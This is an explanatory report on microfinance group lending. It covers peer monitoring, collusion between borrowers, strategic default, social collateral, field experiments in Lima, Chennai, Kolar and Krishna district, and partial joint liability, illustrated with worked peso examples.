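Stiglitz warns that members of large groups will leave monitoring to others, because it takes time, reporting a neighbour creates ill will, and each member bears only a small part of the loss if someone defaults. Suppose that in the earlier example it costs 40 pesos to watch a borrower closely enough to stop her gambling. A single partner who would lose 144 pesos has good reason to do it. If four partners share the same guarantee equally, each would lose only 36 pesos, so none would find it worthwhile to monitor her alone. This favours small groups, although each member of a smaller group owes more when someone fails.

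Even two partners may agree not to monitor each other. *Group lending model under sequential moves* (2010) describes this collusion, in which borrowers save the cost of monitoring and keep the private benefits of doing as they please. If monitoring costs 60 pesos, two women who monitor each other and play safe keep 640 pesos each. If they agree not to monitor and both gamble, they keep 649 each, but the lender receives only 691 pesos per loan instead of 1,100. Each woman would gain a little more by breaking the agreement and monitoring the other, so the agreement depends on trust. Friends who trust each other may therefore be worse guarantors for the lender than acquaintances who do not.

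### Lending to one partner at a time

Chowdhury (2005), in *Group-lending*, finds that if group members borrow simultaneously and the lender does not monitor them, they may monitor one another too little and invest in undesirable projects. Lending to members in turn can correct this. Grameen has done so, while lenders affiliated with the international network ACCION have given all members their loans at once.

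Suppose the second woman will receive a loan worth 700 pesos to her only if the first repays. If the first woman gambles, her chance of repaying falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so the second loses 280 pesos on average. That is almost twice what she would lose through a 400-peso guarantee, and she does not yet have a loan of her own to gamble with. Monitoring and project choice no longer happen at the same time, so the two women cannot directly exchange one favour for the other.

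Chowdhury concludes that sequential lending can work even without joint liability, though with lower repayment. One likely reason is that the first woman to borrow, once she has repaid, has no stake in the second woman's loan unless she is liable for it. However, Chowdhury uses "joint liability" to mean only owing money for a partner, not losing a turn to borrow.

In *Reworking Chowdhury (2005)*, Aniket (2014) objects that Chowdhury's model, which underlies these results, ignores how the borrower and her monitor respond to each other and treats monitoring simply as an investment that raises the chance of discovering the borrower's output. He also points out that Chowdhury does not explain how the lender obtains that output once a peer has found it. These criticisms matter more for the exact conditions Chowdhury derives than for the general point that a woman waiting for a loan has a strong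 reason to monitor the current borrower. In *Group lending model under sequential moves*, the leader works harder and monitors more than the follower.

If only one member of a pair can borrow at a time, half of the projects earn nothing while they wait for funding. A farmer who needs seed in a particular month may not be able to wait at all.

### Peers or a hired monitor

A lender could instead pay a credit officer to watch borrowers. Conning's *Joint-liability Loans Under Moral Hazard* compares individual loans monitored by an outsider with joint-liability loans in a competitive market, and works out where each is best. Another version of the paper is titled *Monitoring by Peers or by Delegates?*

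Neighbours may see more of what a borrower does than a credit officer can, but they can have an advantage as monitors even if they don't. A credit officer on a fixed wage loses nothing when she neglects her job, so the lender has to give her a stake in repayment. Suppose that keeping a borrower from taking risks costs her the equivalent of 40 pesos in effort and raises the chance of repayment from 0.5 to 0.9. She has no wealth that the lender could seize, so it can only offer her a bonus when the borrower repays. Her effort raises her chance of getting the bonus by 0.4, so the bonus must be at least 100 pesos to make the effort worthwhile (0.4 × 100 = 40). The lender then pays it nine times in ten, and so spends an average of 90 pesos per loan on effort that costs the officer 40.

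Two borrowers who watch each other at the same cost of 40 pesos need no bonus, because their guarantees already give them a stake. They keep 660 pesos each, compared with 610 if they had to cover the officer's bonus. But if watching costs the borrowers 60 pesos, they do better by agreeing not to watch each other and gambling instead. The lender is then better off using the officer, even though it has to overpay her.

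Conning describes collusion in monitoring as a limit on peer monitoring and emphasizes that members should not all hold loans at the same time. Many lenders combine peer monitoring with monitoring by their own staff. BULAK's credit officers, for example, met the borrowers every week, so the bank never relied on partners alone.

### Market traders in Lima

These theories are hard to test in the field because lenders seldom see what borrowers do with their money, so experimenters have built loans into games. In *Microfinance Games* (2010), Giné, Jakiela and colleagues ran such games with owners and employees of small businesses in Polvos Azules, a large consumer market in Lima. Between July 2004 and February 2005, 493 people took part in 321 games, each lasting several rounds.

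In every round a player received a loan of 100 points. The safe project returned 200 points for certain, and the risky one returned 600 or nothing with equal probability. The experimenters deducted repayment automatically, so nobody could default strategically. Under joint liability they put players in pairs, and a player whose project succeeded had to cover a partner who failed. In some games anyone who defaulted sat out the remaining rounds, which imitated a lender's refusal of future credit. The experimenters also varied what partners could learn about each other, with these results over the first six rounds:

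| Contract | Chose the risky project | Chose it when defaulters had to sit out | Repaid | Repaid when defaulters had to sit out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual liability | 61% | 34% | 68% | 82% |
| Joint liability, with strangers | 63% | 49% | 88% | 94% |
| Players also learn their partner's choice after each round | 61% | 47% | 90% | 95% |
| Players also sit together and talk | 68% | 58% | 87% | 91% |
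| Players also choose their partner | 69% | 53% | 89% | 94% |

*The figures for games in which defaulters had to sit out cover only players who were still borrowing.*

Joint liability raised repayment by 20 percentage points even when players chose the risky project as often as before. The requirement that partners insure each other explains nearly all of the increase. A pair defaulted only if both partners chose the risky project and both failed. If 63% of players chose it and the experimenters paired them at random, about 10% of pairs should default, which implies a repayment rate of 90%.

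When defaulters had to sit out, joint liability made players take more risk because a partner could save them from exclusion. The threat of exclusion reduced risky choices most under individual liability, where it cut them by almost half.

Information about a partner's choice changed little by itself, which fits the argument that monitoring needs to be backed by some form of punishment. A player who discovered that her partner was gambling could not fine or stop her. She could only gamble in return, which was often sensible. A player who chose the safe project alongside a gambler earned an average of 50 points per round, compared with 225 if she gambled too, because half the time she had to spend her whole profit on her partner's debt.

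Talking let cautious players find out early that their partner took risks. Giné and colleagues classed players as most cautious if they had seldom chosen the risky project under individual liability. When defaulters could keep borrowing, communication raised the rate at which these players chose the risky project by 19 percentage points. Bolder players did not become more careful when they had cautious partners.

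These results contradict Stiglitz less directly than they seem to. In his model, the risky project is worth less on average than the safe one, so a careful partner prevents waste. In the Lima games, the risky project earned an average of 250 points after repayment, compared with 100 for the safe one. The experimenters chose these payoffs partly because almost everyone had picked the safe project in trial games where both earned the same. The games therefore show who takes risks under joint liability when the risky project earns more on average, but they do not test whether partners would stop each other from choosing one that earns less.

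### Microfinance clients in Chennai

Fischer (2010), in *Contract Structure, Risk Sharing, and Investment Choice*, ran a game that let players compensate or restrain their partners. The 256 participants were clients of Mahasemam, a microfinance lender in Chennai, India, and played between March and May 2007. Each received a loan of 40 rupees and picked one of eight projects, ranging from a guaranteed 80 rupees to an even chance of 280 rupees or nothing. Riskier projects returned more on average. Partners could talk, and in most treatments they could also give each other money after seeing their results. Anyone who could not meet the terms of her loan sat out the rest of the game.

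Fischer tested most contracts under both full and limited information. Partners could see each other's choices and earnings under full information, but under limited information a divider hid these, and each player learned only whether her partner had earned enough to repay. In one version of joint liability, a player also needed her partner's approval for her project and had to take the riskless one if her partner refused.

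With limited information, joint liability led the bolder players to take much more risk. The average expected profit of their chosen projects, which Fischer uses to measure risk-taking, rose from 51.3 rupees under individual liability to 64.7. When their projects succeeded, they did not give more to partners who had faced a larger possible debt. Fischer interprets this as free-riding. It resembles the case above where each woman gambles at her partner's expense, although in Chennai the projects themselves were worth taking.

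The increase disappeared when partners could see everything. Requiring a partner's approval had a stronger effect under limited information, reducing risk-taking to 8.3% below ordinary joint liability and 6.3% below individual loans without sharing. Among bolder players, expected profit fell by 22%, to 49.9 rupees. As Stiglitz predicted, partners used their power to block gambles, but they also blocked profitable ones, because a partner shares the loss when a project fails but has no automatic right to a share of the gain.

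The lender gained little from this caution. The default rate was 1.35% under ordinary joint liability, 1.51% with approval, and 2.80% under individual liability with voluntary transfers. As in Lima, the lender seems to have benefited mostly because partners covered one another's losses. Fischer also tried a contract in which partners split all their income equally. Players took somewhat more risk than under individual liability, but they almost always chose projects that together would cover both loans even in the worst outcome, and nobody defaulted.

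Information probably had different effects in the two experiments because players could respond to it in different ways. In Lima they could not pay each other, and the most useful response to a gambling partner was to gamble too. In Chennai a player whose partner could see her gamble risked losing that partner's help when she needed it. Both experiments lasted only a few hours at a time, and most players in Chennai had partners from a different lending centre. Fischer arranged this to limit punishment outside the game, which removed much of the social pressure that partners in a village can use.

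### When monitoring costs money

Players in Lima and Chennai got their information for free, but *Moral Hazard and Peer Monitoring in a Laboratory Microfinance Experiment* (Cason, Gangadharan and Maitra, 2012) compared group loans, where borrowers could pay to monitor each other, with individual loans, where the lender could pay to monitor the borrower.

In the laboratory, when monitoring cost peers less than it cost the lender, peers monitored more, lenders made more loans and borrowers repaid more often. When the cost was the same, group and individual lending performed much alike. Peers' lower costs therefore mattered more in the experiment than any extra motivation from being liable. Neighbours in a real village may not find monitoring so easy. A woman may see her partner's market stall every day and still find it awkward to ask where the loan went. Giné and Karlan examined how easily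 neighbours monitor each other among Green Bank's borrowers as part of their field trials.

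## How partners enforce repayment and why whole groups default

A woman whose stall did well may still prefer to keep the money rather than repay her loan. Besley and Coate (1995), in *Group lending, repayment incentives and social collateral*, found that joint liability affects this decision in two opposite ways. A partner may repay a loan that the borrower would not have repaid, but a woman who would have repaid her own loan may default because she is also liable for her partner's.

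In their model, two women each owe the same amount. When payment falls due, both women and the lender know what each woman has earned. The lender cannot force them to pay, but it can impose a penalty that grows with a defaulter's earnings. The penalty may be the seizure of money or goods, or harassment and damage to her reputation. Arnold, Reeder and Steger (2013), in *On the Viability of Group Lending when Microfinance Meets the Market*, restate the model and point out that each woman can always find the money, if necessary by selling her belongings. Every default in the model is therefore strategic. In Ghatak's and Stiglitz's models, by contrast, a borrower whose project fails has nothing to pay with.

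### Paying for two

Suppose each woman owes 1,000 pesos, her earnings are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6,000 pesos, and the penalty for default is half of what she earned. With an individual loan, she repays if the penalty would be at least 1,000 pesos, which means she earned 2,000 or more. Borrowers therefore repay two thirds of individual loans.

Under joint liability, the lender punishes both women unless it receives the full 2,000 pesos. Each first decides whether to offer her own 1,000. If only one offers, she must then either pay for both or withdraw and take the penalty. She pays for both only if she has earned at least 4,000 pesos. The women's earnings are independent, so the possible outcomes are:

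| What the two women earned | Probability | Loans repaid under individual liability | Loans repaid under joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both under 2,000 pesos | 1/9 | None | None |
| One under 2,000, the other 2,000 to 4,000 | 2/9 | One | None |
| One under 2,000, the other over 4,000 | 2/9 | One | Both |
| Both over 2,000 | 4/9 | Both | Both |
| Share of loans repaid | | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In two ninths of pairs, a woman with high earnings repays her partner's loan as well as her own. In another two ninths, a woman with middling earnings defaults on her own loan because she would have to repay both. These effects cancel out, so the lender collects as much as it would from individual loans.

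They cancel out only because of the numbers in this example. Let a be the probability that a borrower would not repay an individual loan. A pair defaults if both women are unwilling to pay, which has a probability of a², or if one is unwilling and the other would pay for one loan but not two. With earnings spread evenly from zero, the middle band is as likely as the lowest one, so the second case has a probability of 2a². As long as a is no more than one half, the default rates are

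a under individual liability, and 3a² under joint liability

Joint liability therefore raises repayment only if a is below one third. If each woman owed 800 pesos instead of 1,000, the women would repay 79% of joint-liability loans and 73% of individual ones. If each owed 1,200, they would repay 52% and 60%, respectively. Joint liability helps a lender that already can collect most of its loans, but reduces repayment when loans are expensive or penalties are weak.

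A bad season can make joint liability reduce repayment instead of raising it. If the most a woman could earn fell from 6,000 to 4,000 pesos, borrowers would repay half of individual loans but only a quarter of joint-liability ones, because nobody would be willing to repay her partner's loan as well as her own. Something similar seems to have happened in Zimbabwe. Arnold and colleagues cite Bratton's 1986 account of credit schemes there, in which group loans were repaid much better than individual loans in good years but worse after the drought of 1982–83.

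The repayment rate also doesn't measure what penalties cost borrowers. A woman with an individual loan never takes a penalty of more than 1,000 pesos, because she would rather repay the loan. Under joint liability, a woman who earned 3,000 pesos and whose partner is unwilling to repay takes a penalty of 1,500. In the original example, penalties cost the average borrower 278 pesos under joint liability and 167 under individual liability, although the lender collects 667 pesos per loan in both cases.

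The table also assumes that partners can coordinate. Two women who have each earned 3,000 pesos would both rather pay 1,000 than take a penalty of 1,500. But if each expects the other to refuse, neither gains anything by offering, and both default. Besley and Coate, like Ahlin and Townsend, assume that such a pair reaches the outcome both women prefer. If such pairs always failed to coordinate, the repayment rate under joint liability would drop from two thirds to five ninths. Two neighbours can probably coordinate by talking, since a woman who offers to pay can still withdraw if her partner refuses. In a centre of 30 borrowers, each has to guess what many others will do.

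### What a borrower loses by letting her partner down

So far the partners have put no pressure on each other. When one woman has earned 3,000 pesos and the other 1,500, the first would like to repay her own 1,000, but her partner refuses to pay, so she incurs a penalty of 1,500 instead. She is 500 pesos worse off and has good reason to be angry. Economists use the term **social collateral** for the relationships and standing that a borrower loses by letting her partners down.

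Suppose this loss is worth 500 pesos to a woman who refuses to pay when her partner wants to. If she has earned 1,000 pesos, she now loses 500 in penalties and 500 in goodwill by defaulting, as much as she would lose by paying. The level of earnings at which she pays her own share falls from 2,000 pesos to 1,000. Half of the pairs that would have defaulted because a middling earner gave up now repay, and the repayment rate rises from two thirds to seven ninths, or 78%. If the sanction were worth more than 1,000 pesos, every woman with a willing partner would pay, and the rate would reach eight ninths.

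Social pressure does not help when neither woman wants to pay. Two partners who have each earned 1,500 pesos would both rather take a 750-peso penalty than pay 1,000, so neither blames the other for defaulting. The assumption that partners reach the outcome they prefer leads to repayment when both have earned 3,000 pesos, but to default here. If fear of each other's disapproval made such pairs pay, the repayment rate with a 500-peso sanction would be 81% instead of 78%.

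In Besley and Coate's model, the sanction that a borrower faces from her partner for refusing to repay depends on how much the partner, who is willing to repay, loses as a result. Ahlin and Townsend note that a stiffer penalty from the lender can then discourage default both directly and by increasing the partner's loss, which leads to a harsher sanction. By the same logic, partners may stop pressing each other to repay if the lender is known to be lenient.

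Models of group lending usually treat the sanctions against defaulters as a fixed penalty. Daripa (2015), in *Enforcing Repayment*, instead derives them from the help that villagers give each other in bad times, which a borrower loses by defaulting. The threat works only on people who can sustain such an arrangement, and they differ in how much they dislike risk. A woman with a steady income from a son in the city would probably lose less if her neighbours stopped helping her than one who may need to borrow rice from them next month.

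There is some evidence that defaulting harms a borrower's relationships with other group members. Arnold and colleagues cite a study of Peruvian borrowers by Karlan, in which members were three to six times as likely to report that friendship, trust or willingness to trade had worsened with someone who left the group in default as with someone who left without defaulting. Part of this difference may arise because defaulters were already harder to get on with before they left. Arnold and colleagues also cite an experiment by Carpenter and Williams in which small borrowers in Paraguay accepted a cost to monitor one another and to send messages of disapproval. Groups whose members were more inclined to monitor in the experiment had less severe repayment problems.

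In the Thai survey that Ahlin and Townsend used, groups also repaid better in villages where a defaulter was more likely to lose access to credit from everyone in the village. This pattern was clearest in the poor northeast, where commercial banks were scarce and Besley and Coate's model fitted best. In the richer central region, Ghatak's model of partner choice fitted better. Strategic default may therefore be a bigger problem where courts and banks are weak, although the survey did not measure strategic default itself.

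Arnold and colleagues also work out what social sanctions are worth to borrowers when lenders compete and just cover their costs. In their main example, a lender must recover 1.10 for every unit it lends:

| | Individual liability | Joint liability without social sanctions | Joint liability with strong social sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each borrower owes per unit lent | 1.42 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
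| Share of loans repaid | 77% | 83% | 98% |
| What a borrower keeps on average | 1.73 | 1.72 | 1.93 |

Without social sanctions, joint-liability loans are cheaper and borrowers repay more of them, but borrowers are slightly better off with individual loans because joint liability carries heavier penalties. In calculations using 223 combinations of assumptions, individual loans left borrowers better off at an average of 44% of the lending costs for which joint liability allowed a lower interest rate.

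Strong social sanctions reverse the result, partly because nobody in the model ever has to carry them out. Everyone pays in time to avoid them, except when both partners want to default. In a real village, neighbours will sometimes misjudge a partner and punish her for bad luck. The threat can be harsh even when it works perfectly. In the peso example, a woman who earned 200 pesos and whose partner is willing to repay would sell her belongings to pay 1,000, and the lender would record this as a success.

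### The Kolar edict

By 2008, microfinance lenders in southern Karnataka, India, were growing so fast that their staff often lent to women who already owed money elsewhere. A slump in silk reeling, a major local trade, made the weekly payments harder to meet. On 28 January 2009, after a well-known resident whose wife was deep in debt attempted suicide, the Anjuman Committee, a Muslim religious body in the town of Kolar, forbade all Muslims to repay microfinance loans. Its stated reason was that Islam prohibits charging interest. Muslim borrowers stopped paying at once, and similar bans followed in other towns.

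The edict did not apply to Hindus, but many of them were in groups with borrowers it did apply to. *Strategic Default in joint liability groups* (Giné, Krishnaswamy and Ponce, 2011) used this to test whether borrowers default because their partners do. Under the lenders' rules, as in the model, one member's unpaid debt made her whole group ineligible for new loans. To clear the debt, the remaining members would each have to pay a third more if a quarter of the group stopped paying, and double if half did.

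The researchers matched records from seven of the eight largest lenders in the towns of Kolar and Ramanagara. The data cover 54,435 loans to 33,862 borrowers in 2,531 groups. A group here is a whole centre, typically of about 20 women. A simple comparison of centres could mislead, because Hindus who join mostly Muslim centres may differ from other Hindus. The researchers therefore also tested whether a woman with loans from more than one centre was more likely to default in the centre with more Muslim members.

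After the edict, each extra percentage point in the Muslim share of a centre's members raised a Hindu borrower's probability of default by about 0.5 points across all loans to Hindus, and by 0.4 points among Hindus with several loans in mixed centres. So if 60% of a centre's members were Muslim instead of 20%, a Hindu borrower's probability of default would be 16 to 20 points higher. For Muslim borrowers, each extra point in the Muslim share raised the probability of default by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

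Giné and colleagues conclude that strict joint liability probably led people to default who would otherwise have paid. The lenders did not let their staff reschedule payments or treat willing members separately. Members who were willing to pay saw little point in doing so, because the lender would class them as defaulters anyway. In a survey of about 800 households, 89% of Hindus and 95% of Muslims who had missed a payment said they had the money but chose not to pay.

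The researchers also consider whether the edict just made default seem more acceptable. They argue that a woman with several loans would then have defaulted on all of them, not mainly on those in centres with many Muslims. This rules out a general change in attitude, but she may still have copied the people around her at each meeting, or felt awkward about paying in front of neighbours who were refusing to. Either could produce the same pattern without joint liability.

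The results for Muslim borrowers are even harder to interpret. A Muslim woman in a mostly Muslim centre faced a larger shared debt, but she was also surrounded by people who could see whether she obeyed the edict. The lender had relied on her concern for her standing among her neighbours as social collateral, but it did not control that concern, which now gave her a reason not to repay.

The data also show less all-or-nothing behaviour than the model predicts. In many centres some members defaulted while others kept paying, even though the lenders enforced joint liability across the whole centre. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its estimates could change. But comparing one woman's behaviour in different centres gives much better evidence that default spreads between partners than comparing good and bad groups.

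### Recovery from the Krishna defaults

An earlier crisis in the neighbouring state of Andhra Pradesh shows how partners influenced each other after a lender suspended joint liability. On 9 March 2006, the chief administrator of Krishna district closed more than 50 branches of two large lenders, Share and Spandana, and told borrowers to stop repaying. Within two days, every borrower had stopped. Spandana soon resumed collection, but it publicly suspended joint liability and promised a new loan to anyone who repaid her old one, however late.

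In *Peer Effects and Loan Repayment*, Breza followed about 115,000 of these loans in 5,340 centres. By November 2009, borrowers had repaid about 43% of them in full. A woman was 64 percentage points more likely to repay if everyone else in her centre repaid than if nobody else did. But members of a centre share an employer, a credit officer or a bad harvest, so much of this difference may not come from their influence on each other.

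To separate the two, Breza used the timing of the crisis. Each loan ran for 50 weeks, and the borrower could expect a larger one when she finished. A woman in week 48 had only two instalments left before her next loan, compared with 48 for a woman in week 2. More than 60% of borrowers near the end of a loan eventually repaid, compared with less than 20% of those near the beginning. Groups in the same centre had often started at different times, so women happened to have partners with stronger or weaker reasons to repay.

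Breza estimates that a borrower was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to repay if everyone else in her centre did. The influence came from the women she met each week, and Breza found no clear effect from the rest of the village. It seems to have mainly helped the lender, since partners close to finishing their loans made others more likely to repay, while partners who had only just started did not make them measurably less likely to. The first and last members to repay had particularly large effects.

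The Krishna results show that borrowers can follow one another without a joint-liability clause, so some of the default in Kolar may have been imitation. But the effect in Kolar was larger. Extrapolated, the Kolar estimates imply a difference of 40 to 50 points between having no Muslim members and having only Muslim members, even though not every Muslim member defaulted. This suggests that the clause contributed to the defaults in Kolar. The comparison is rough, because Breza measured how borrowers resumed repayment over several years, whereas the Kolar data show how they stopped.

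Breza concludes that Spandana was probably right to suspend joint liability. With joint liability, a woman who wanted a new loan would have had to wait for her partners to repay or pay for them. Without it, she could repay first and set an example. In Breza's simulations, influence between members raised the lender's expected revenue from the defaulted loans by 10%. Spacing the start dates of groups' loans as widely as possible within a centre also raised simulated expected revenue, by about a quarter compared with starting them all together, because some members would always be close to finishing repayment when a crisis came.

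### Making partners liable for less

A willing borrower may default too because she owes too much for her partner, so a lender could ask her for less. Suppose that in the peso example a woman must pay only half of her defaulting partner's loan, and the lender still penalises the partner. She owes 1,500 pesos in total instead of 2,000, and pays if she has earned at least 3,000. The share of pairs in which a willing woman defaults too falls from two ninths to one ninth, while the share in which she pays something for her partner rises from two ninths to three ninths.

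The lender collects less from each rescue, but partners make more of them. It receives 694 pesos per loan on average, compared with 667 under either individual liability or full joint liability. Half is the best proportion in this example. With less liability, the lender forgoes money that partners would have paid, and with more, too many partners default.

Treb Allen's *Optimal (Partial) Group Liability in Microfinance Lending* (2016) examines voluntary help between members. A woman who would lose something if her partner defaulted has a reason to contribute to her partner's payments. Increasing her liability encourages her to help more, until the burden becomes so heavy that she prefers to default herself.

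Allen tested the theory with records from a large Mexican lender whose loan officers differed in how much liability they enforced. Default was highest where officers enforced very little or very much, and lower in between. Allen estimates from these differences that holding members to 50% liability could reduce the incidence of default by about 14% and raise borrowers' welfare by about 5%. But the officers' choices were not random, since an officer might have become strict because a group was already in trouble, or lenient because the debt was hopeless. The estimates also depend on Allen's model being right about why people default.

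Partial liability also has limits in a crisis like Kolar. If half of a centre refuses to pay, each remaining member still owes an extra half of a loan, which most members may not have. Capping each borrower's liability at a fixed amount would protect them better but leave the lender with nearly all of the loss.

Uras, Carli and colleagues (2026), in *Reviving Joint Liability Contracts*, argue that when all members have identical terms, partners may monitor each other too little and default together. They propose changing who is responsible by making one member the lead borrower, who pays a different interest rate from the others. In an experiment, this arrangement increased monitoring and repayment, especially among borrowers who found joint liability acceptable.

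### Asking borrowers about each other

In Besley and Coate's model, the lender can see what borrowers have earned. Few microfinance lenders can, but borrowers often know each other's earnings. In *Is Grameen Lending Efficient?*, Rai and Sjostrom (2004) study cross-reporting, in which the lender asks group members to report on one another.

Suppose the lender cannot see what borrowers earn, so it threatens every defaulter with the same penalty of 1,500 pesos. One woman has earned 3,000 pesos, while her partner has earned nothing and has nothing to sell. The first woman would rather take the penalty than pay 2,000 pesos for both loans. Both therefore default, and together they suffer penalties of 3,000 pesos over a debt of 2,000.

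Now suppose the lender asks the unlucky woman what her partner earned, and raises the partner's penalty to 2,500 pesos if the partner could have paid for both. The successful woman now prefers to pay the 2,000. The unlucky woman has some bargaining power because she can expose a partner who refuses to help. The lender must not reward her for accusing her partner, or she could gain by accusing one who also had nothing.

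The successful woman could bribe her partner to keep quiet. If silence saves her 1,000 pesos in penalties, she may have to offer up to that much, which is exactly what her partner needs to repay her own loan. The bribe would then have much the same effect as help. In their more general model, Rai and Sjostrom find that cross-reporting still works when borrowers agree between themselves what to tell the lender. They also find that without such reports, neither individual nor joint-liability loans are efficient. Credit officers can easily ask for this information at group meetings, although members may be reluctant to accuse a neighbour in public.

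The result depends on borrowers being unable to fully enforce agreements with each other. Before taking the loans, both women would gain from agreeing that whoever succeeds will pay for whoever fails. If they could enforce this agreement in every circumstance, they would insure each other fully. The lender would then need neither reports nor joint liability, since the women would help each other on individual loans, as some borrowers do in practice. *Is Grameen Lending Efficient?* concludes that any case for joint liability must assume that borrowers cannot make such agreements complete. Cross-reporting is useful when partners know each other's earnings but cannot hold each other to a promise once one of them has the money.

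## When partners are kin, act as one or fail together

Most of the models so far describe two women who bargain at arm's length and whose projects succeed or fail independently. Two sisters who farm neighbouring plots, however, can rely on each other's promises, and the same drought will probably ruin both. Ahlin and Townsend worked out how cooperation and shared luck affect repayment by adding them to four standard models: Ghatak's model of partner choice, Stiglitz's model of project choice, the cosigner model of Banerjee, Besley and Guinnane, and Besley and Coate's model of strategic default.

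### Partners who act as one

Ahlin and Townsend use "cooperation" to mean that partners can make any agreement about their actions and enforce it at no cost. Such partners do whatever is best for the pair, and one compensates the other if necessary. Ghatak's borrowers have nothing to agree on once they have paired up, but cooperation matters in the other three models.

In Stiglitz's model, cooperation improves repayment because it ends free-riding. The women in the project-choice example choose risky projects if they decide separately, but safe ones if they can hold each other to an agreement.

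In the cosigner model, cooperation can lower repayment, because a cosigner who acts alone ignores what a safer project costs the borrower. Suppose the cosigner owes only 80 pesos if the loan fails, and can spend 16 pesos to threaten the borrower with a 40-peso penalty. The threat raises the borrower's probability of success from 0.5 to 0.9, which saves the cosigner 32 pesos on average, so she makes it. But the safer project costs the borrower 40 pesos, which leaves the pair 24 pesos worse off than without the threat. If they could enforce an agreement, the borrower might pay the cosigner 25 pesos not to interfere, and the lender would receive 665 pesos on average instead of 1,133.

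When punishment is expensive, cooperation instead makes projects safer. In the earlier version of this example, a cosigner who owed 400 pesos stopped at a success probability of 0.7, because each further peso of penalty would have cost her more than four pesos. Raising the probability to 0.9 would cost the borrower 20 pesos and save the cosigner 80, so two women who could bargain would agree to do it. Cooperation makes projects safer if one more peso of penalty would cost the cosigner more than one peso, and riskier if it would cost her less.

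Cooperation can also raise or lower repayment in Besley and Coate's model. Cooperating partners repay if their combined penalties for default would at least equal their joint debt. In the repayment example, the penalty is half of what a woman earned and the pair owes 2,000 pesos, so they repay if they earned at least 4,000 pesos between them, as 78% of pairs do. Partners who put no pressure on each other repay 67% of loans, and partners who can threaten severe social sanctions repay 89%.

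The difference between 78% and 89% comes from cases in which, for example, one woman has earned 3,000 pesos and her partner 500. If the partner fears severe sanctions, she sells belongings to repay the 1,000 pesos she owes. If the two cooperate, the partner defaults instead, takes a penalty of 250 pesos and saves 750. Her default costs the first woman 500 pesos, because the first woman then takes a penalty of 1,500 instead of paying 1,000. The partner can compensate her in full and still be 250 pesos better off.

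Ahlin and Townsend therefore doubt that strong social ties always help a lender. They also point out that a high repayment rate may only mean that partners punish one another more harshly than they would have agreed to beforehand.

### What a lender can still gain when partners collude

Two women who have agreed to choose risky projects are unlikely to report each other to the lender, but the lender can still see whether their projects succeed. In the project-choice example, partners who act as one would choose risky projects with two individual loans but safe ones under joint liability with q = 0.4, because a successful project must then help pay for a failed one. The pair is in effect one borrower with two projects, who can no longer keep all the profit from one and default on the other.

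In *Moral Hazard, Collusion and Group Lending* (2003), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Patrick Rey found that when members can see each other's effort, collusion reduces the advantage of group lending over individual lending but does not eliminate it. In the example, however, the remaining advantage depends entirely on the two projects sometimes having different results.

### Partners who succeed and fail together

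Outcome correlation, written ρ, measures how much partners' projects succeed and fail together, from 0 for independent projects to 1 for projects that always have the same result. The second column shows Ahlin and Townsend's joint probabilities for two borrowers with the same probability of success p. The other columns show their values for two safe borrowers with p = 0.9.

| Outcome | Probability | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
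|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | p² + ρ × p(1 − p) | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.90 |
| Only the first succeeds | p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Only the second succeeds | p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Both fail | (1 − p)² + ρ × p(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.10 |

Each woman still succeeds nine times in ten, whatever ρ is. But the lender collects q only when one partner succeeds and the other fails, so a borrower's expected payment per unit lent is now

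p × r + p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) × q

The first joint-liability contract in this report, with r = 1.15 and q = 0.5, brings in an average of 1,080 pesos on a 1,000-peso loan when projects are independent, but only 1,035 if partners always succeed or fail together. An individual loan at r = 1.2 brings in an average of 1,080 pesos in either case. A lender that underestimates correlation therefore loses money on its joint-liability loans, but not on its individual ones.

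**Partner choice.** In the sorting example with q = 0.4, a successful woman expected to pay 0.04 per unit lent for her guarantee in a safe pair and 0.16 in a risky one. A correlation of ρ multiplies both amounts by (1 − ρ), so the safe borrower's discount of 0.12 shrinks to 0.06 at ρ = 0.5 and disappears at ρ = 1. Ahlin and Townsend confirm that borrowers still sort by risk when correlation is positive, but sorting is worth less to them.

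The discount becomes too small to keep safe borrowers well before it disappears. In the example where joint liability brought them back, a safe woman could earn 330 pesos from other work or keep 347 pesos by borrowing. As ρ rises, the lender collects fewer guarantees and must raise r to break even. Once ρ passes about 0.40, borrowing would leave her with less than 330 pesos, so she stops borrowing again.

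**Project choice.** If the lender adjusts r to break even, partners who both choose safe projects keep 700 pesos each, whatever the correlation ρ. If ρ is the same for safe and risky projects, partners who both choose risky ones keep 649 pesos each at ρ = 0, 689 at ρ = 0.5 and 729 at ρ = 1. With q = 0.4, partners go back to choosing risky projects once ρ passes about 0.64.

The lender could respond by raising q. At ρ = 0.8, it would need a q of about 0.72. But a safe project yields only 2,000 pesos, so once ρ exceeds about 0.82, a successful safe borrower couldn't pay both her own debt and the guarantee needed to prevent gambling.

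If two women always earn the same amount, they always agree on whether to repay, so neither has to repay for the other or defaults because of her. In the repayment example, both default if they have earned less than 2,000 pesos and pay if they have earned more, as they would on individual loans. Social sanctions have no effect because neither woman ever wants to pay when her partner does not.

| Social sanctions between partners | Loans repaid, independent earnings | Loans repaid, identical earnings |
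|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% |
| Worth 500 pesos | 78% | 67% |
| Severe | 89% | 67% |

Correlated earnings can raise repayment in this model. In the bad season described earlier, partners with independent earnings repaid only 25% of joint-liability loans because willing borrowers defaulted when paired with unwilling ones. Partners with identical earnings would repay 50%, the same as on individual loans.

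### When correlation appears to improve repayment

Ahlin and Townsend find that correlation improves repayment in Ghatak's and Stiglitz's models, which seems to contradict the examples above. The main reason is that they hold the interest rate r fixed. With correlation, the lender collects on fewer guarantees but doesn't raise the rate to compensate, so joint-liability loans become cheaper for borrowers.

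Suppose r stays at 1.352 in the sorting example and a safe woman could earn 360 pesos from other work. With independent projects, borrowing leaves her 347 pesos, so she doesn't borrow. At ρ = 0.5, borrowing leaves her 365 pesos, so she does, and the average borrower becomes safer. The lender receives 1,047 pesos per loan, more than the 907 it got when only risky women borrowed, but less than the 1,080 it needs. A subsidized lender could keep lending on these terms, and its repayment record would look better.

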